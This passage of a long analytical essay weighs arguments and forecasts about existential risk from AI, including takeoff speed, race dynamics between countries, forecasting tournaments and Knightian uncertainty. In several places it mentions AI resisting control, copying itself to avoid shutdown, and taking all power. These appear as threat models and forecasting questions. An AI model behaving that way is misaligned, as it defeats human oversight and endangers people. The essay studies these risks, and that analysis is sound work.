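Fixing problems in successive versions of AI takes time, and there would be little time in a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Barnett and his co-authors argue that AI will instead pass through a long middle range in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They place Microsoft in that range today, because nobody could simply switch the company off, but it could not conquer the world.

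In November 2025 Birnbaum reposted an article on this question from the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In it, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill ask what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI software. The answer depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress feeds on itself and accelerates if r is above 1, and fizzles out if r is below 1.

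Ho and Whitfill use counts of published papers to measure effort and get central estimates above 1, with ranges that extend below 1. But research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI researchers cannot increase as easily as their own numbers. In a simple model where computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input, the estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1 in every case. Ho and Whitfill think the data and models are too poor to settle the matter, and they call for experiments.

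Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes a firmer estimate, giving a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That would still be much slower than the old picture of a machine becoming superintelligent in minutes, which Grace thought had little support. People would still have intermediate systems to learn from, but they would have perhaps a third as much time to find and fix each problem, and would rely increasingly on AI to help.

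### The case for racing

The argument from international game theory assumes that all this goes well and AI stays aligned. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why a country would then do best to race. Each cell gives the first country's payoff and then its rival's:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **Race** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the two countries have a reason to seek an enforceable agreement even if AI is perfectly safe.

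Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, brings a probability q of a catastrophe worth −100 to each. Against a rival who holds back, racing pays

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

which is more than 6 only if q is below 4/110, or about 3.6%. Against a rival who races, joining in pays 4 − 104q and holding back pays 2 − 102q. Joining is still better, because the country faces the danger whatever it does.

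Above 3.6%, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each country wants to do what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. With q at 10%, both countries get 6 if they hold back and −6.4 if they race. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 20% likely to do so. With q at 5%, the threshold is about 56%. Inspections that make each side more confident that the other will hold back can therefore change what both should do. In the original game, inspections could not do this without some penalty for cheating.

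The conclusion that a country should always join a race also rests on the doubtful assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Competition could lead both sides to cut corners on safety. If one racer brings a 5% risk and two bring 7%, joining is worth about −3.3 and staying out −3.1, so a country should hold back even when its rival doesn't. On the EA Forum, harfe similarly objected that a race between the United States and China would increase the risk. Birnbaum conceded in reply that the argument supports acceleration and does not count against the risk. By these numbers, it supports acceleration only for someone who already thinks the risk is small or has given up on the other side cooperating.

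### Intractability and the calls to slow down

The intractability argument, which Birnbaum qualified, is a broader case for giving up. In the game above, effort doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. When both countries race, reducing q from 10% to 8% is worth about 2.1 to each, slightly more than either gains by joining the race.

The argument also conflates the technical problem of aligning AI with the political problem of getting people to hold back. If alignment is intractable, q stays high, and holding back becomes more valuable. Only someone who thinks both problems are hopeless has a reason to stop trying, and that person should be more worried about extinction than almost anyone.

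In 2026 people inside the industry began to treat the political problem as worth trying to solve. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI also paused development of highly capable models while it examined its safeguards, according to IANS.

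In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments and outside testing more easily than small ones can. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models. A company can also profit from a rule that reduces the risk, so the charge is a reason to examine each measure, but not to think q is low.

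The harder objection, which comes from the game itself, is that an American law would bind American companies while a rival abroad could go on racing. The employees at least addressed this in their letter by asking for an international effort. But governments would also have to agree roughly on how large the danger is. A government that puts q at 1% will want to race whatever its rival does. If a second racer adds no danger, a rival that puts q at 10% then does best to race as well.

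## What forecasters, past cases and deep uncertainty can show

Governments will find it hard to agree on how large the danger from AI is, because well-informed people failed to agree after arguing about it for months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the others were mainly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. The tournament is the best evidence for Birnbaum's point that many superforecasters are sceptical of that danger.

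### The forecasting tournament

The institute and Rose Hadshar describe a process in four stages, during which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause each by 2100 were:

| | Extinction | Catastrophe |
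|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 12% |

The organisers couldn't reward forecasters for being right about extinction, so they rewarded them for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of specialists (only five people). This would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' opinions were also good at predicting the future. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

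The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion left both sides' views roughly unchanged. They think this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if they looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since they would not soon be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

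The superforecasters' 0.38% offers only limited reassurance. One of the main arguments their teams gave was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good argument against extinction, but an AI that took all power and left those people alone would still have caused an existential catastrophe. Some participants also doubted that advanced AI would arrive by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100. They raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, and to 3% for extinction by 2200.

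The specialists' 3% has other weaknesses. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, commenters noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Wording also matters, since the public's estimates were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

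When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share despite their disagreement. Anyone who cites the superforecasters against worrying about AI should also mention this result.

### Sceptics and worriers working together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, in a project it called an adversarial collaboration. It chose eleven because they were worried about AI and eleven because they were not. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical member of the worried group spent 31.

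The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who were far apart, so the size of this gap doesn't show how far experts and forecasters differ in general. The small change in the estimates is more informative, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well and misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

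One EA Forum commenter took the result as a strong sign that the case for doom is not good enough, because it had failed to persuade smart people with a record of accurate predictions. But the sceptics' case was only slightly more persuasive. In terms of odds, the worried group's estimate fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, and many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

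The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the worriers gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The worriers' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worriers gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI would have such large effects.

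The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. But the organisers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

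### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. For three language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by then at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. A reader who had thought the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely to be right should, on the Olympiad result alone, favour the specialists' view by nearly 4 to 1.

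This doesn't carry over to extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much of green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simply assuming that nothing would change. More accurate forecasters were as worried about the long run as less accurate ones.

The results do undermine doubt about how fast AI will improve, which is one reason for a low estimate. A reader who trusts the superforecasters about everything else could use their 1% or 3% instead of 0.38%. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI and still gave only 0.12%, so a reader who shares their reasons need not change their own estimate much.

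### Expert opinion in late 2026

Since Birnbaum wrote, more people who build AI have said publicly that it might kill everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. CBS News reported Hubinger's own estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

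*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects other estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, Amodei at 10–25% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun also calls every estimate a wild guess, and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The superforecasters partly agree with his comparison. They thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

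These are the views of people whom journalists chose to quote. A survey is better evidence. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This makes it harder to present the worried side as a fringe, but it doesn't translate into a p(doom), since a researcher could favour slowing or stopping because of job losses or cyberattacks.

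Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), objects that the warnings are nothing new and that journalists have barely questioned where they come from. People assume that those who build AI know best. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate and encouraged a myth of geniuses whose creations are so brilliant that they are dangerous. He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on whether governments would notice a dangerous system and stop it. But Coxon gave up his job and Hinton left Google to speak more freely, so commercial interest is a poor explanation of their warnings.

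A reader who defers equally to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration could average their estimates of 0.12% and 20% in two ways. The ordinary average is about 10%. Converting the estimates to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds equivalent to a probability of about 1.7%. Forecasters use both methods, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one here. The superforecasters' disagreement is a good reason for someone at 20% to lower their estimate, but how far depends on which method they use, and the superforecasters' track record can't show which is right.

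### Choosing a reference class

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration started from different past cases. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers pointed out that when humans arrived on a new continent, many of its large mammals died out.

A simple rule shows how much this choice matters. If something has happened *k* times in *n* past cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The extra terms keep the answer above zero for things that have never happened. With invented counts, it gives:

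| Reference class | Record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0 of 500 came true | 0.2% |
| Major new technologies | 0 of 100 caused human extinction | 1% |
| Large species that met a more capable one | 50 of 100 died out | 50% |

A reader who gives a 90% chance to AI belonging with earlier technologies, and 10% to its belonging with displaced species, should have a starting estimate of the risk of about 6%, nearly all of it from the comparison with displaced species. To start from a low number, she has to be very confident that AI will not resemble a rival species.

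*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an EA Forum post, goes further and proposes starting from a probability of zero, since humans have never gone extinct. Taken literally, this means no amount of evidence could ever raise the estimate, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The record is also biased. If an earlier prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it, so survivors will always find that such predictions have failed.

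The species comparison is also flawed. People design and test AI systems and can switch off ones that behave badly, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Humans have also left many less intelligent species alive, including raccoons, which one team in the tournament gave as an example of animals too harmless to be worth exterminating. Whether AI is more like a steam engine or a rival species depends on whether it will pursue goals that conflict with ours and be able to act on them, which are steps 2 to 4 of the standard case. Birnbaum was right that there is no good reference class, but that is no reason to expect a low probability, and readers still have to judge the premises.

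The intuition that the idea is weird has a similar problem. Birnbaum's main critic on LessWrong replied that intuition should be extraordinarily bad at judging an event unique in history. Suppose the claim that AI will destroy humanity would strike 95% of people as weird if it were false and 90% if it were true. Finding it weird then lowers a p(doom) of 20% to about 19%. Some teams in the tournament even treated the risk's strangeness as a reason to worry, because people might invest too little in preventing a risk that seems strange.

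### Whether anyone can give a probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, as in a casino, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. The fullest case for treating AI catastrophe as uncertain in this sense is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but they think nothing is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which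 they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. But their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and only slightly on those. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

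They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people in the AI safety community can show commitment by giving a high p(doom). They conclude that governments should adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

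This is a strong case against treating 10% as a measurement, and Hinton concedes much of it in his remark about wild guesses. The conclusion about restrictions is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting on the essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would raise it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the two sides differently because they think whoever wants to restrict others should carry the burden of proof. But that is a principle about political legitimacy, and someone can accept it without believing that the risk is small.

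A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended the use of numbers by pointing out that "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one, and that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This example supports forecasting, but the question was settled within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of nearer and less unusual events, such as AI's performance on tests. For p(doom), her stronger argument is that giving a number lets people see where they disagree and what would change their minds.

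### Acting without a probability

Commenting on Birnbaum's EA Forum announcement, Caleb Maresca asked why Knightian uncertainty would count against the risk at all, arguing that deep uncertainty should make people more careful. Another commenter took the argument to be only against assigning a p(doom). This more charitable reading leaves open what anyone should do.

Sometimes a decision doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose we know only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 50%, and that a precaution certain to prevent it costs $1 for every $1,000 the catastrophe would destroy. At 0.1% the precaution breaks even, and at any higher probability its expected savings exceed its cost. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 500 can therefore all support it.

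Few real precautions are so cheap or so certain. In general, if *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *e* the chance that the precaution prevents it, *L* the loss and *c* the cost, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* > *c* / (*e* × *L*).

A precaution that costs 20 is worth taking only if *p* is above 2%. If it costs 1 but works only one time in ten, *p* has to be above 1%. If it costs 20 and works one time in ten, *p* has to be above 20%. All three thresholds fall inside the range, so people still need at least a rough idea of the probability. A precaution can also backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If the precaution that costs 1 and works one time in ten also adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, its threshold rises from 1% to 2%.

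Maresca's instinct could be made into a rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In the example, this means assuming that *p* is 50%, which makes the precaution worth buying at any price up to 500. At a price of 400, people would give up 40% of what they have to avoid a danger that might be only 0.1%. Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret. At the same price, buying could leave them 399 worse off than not buying, while not buying could leave them 100 worse off than buying, so under this rule they should not buy. Recognising that the uncertainty is Knightian isn't enough to decide which rule to use.

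The formula is also open to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. As *L* grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss because of all the people who would never be born, any precaution with some chance of working is justified, however small *p* is. To avoid this conclusion, one has to limit the loss or ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Most of the disputed estimates are far too large to ignore on those grounds.

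### Very high estimates

Birnbaum wrote on LessWrong that Knightian uncertainty makes very high p(doom) estimates just as implausible as very low ones. Strictly, it would count equally against a moderate estimate such as 20%, so the remark makes more sense as a point about how much evidence an extreme estimate needs.

Whether Birnbaum's symmetry holds depends on the probability a person starts with. It holds for someone who starts at 50%, because reaching either 99.99% or 0.01% takes evidence that changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000. Someone who starts at 1%, because she thinks of AI as one more new technology, can reach 0.01% with evidence that changes the odds by a factor of about 100, but she would need a factor of about a million to reach Yampolskiy's 99.99%.
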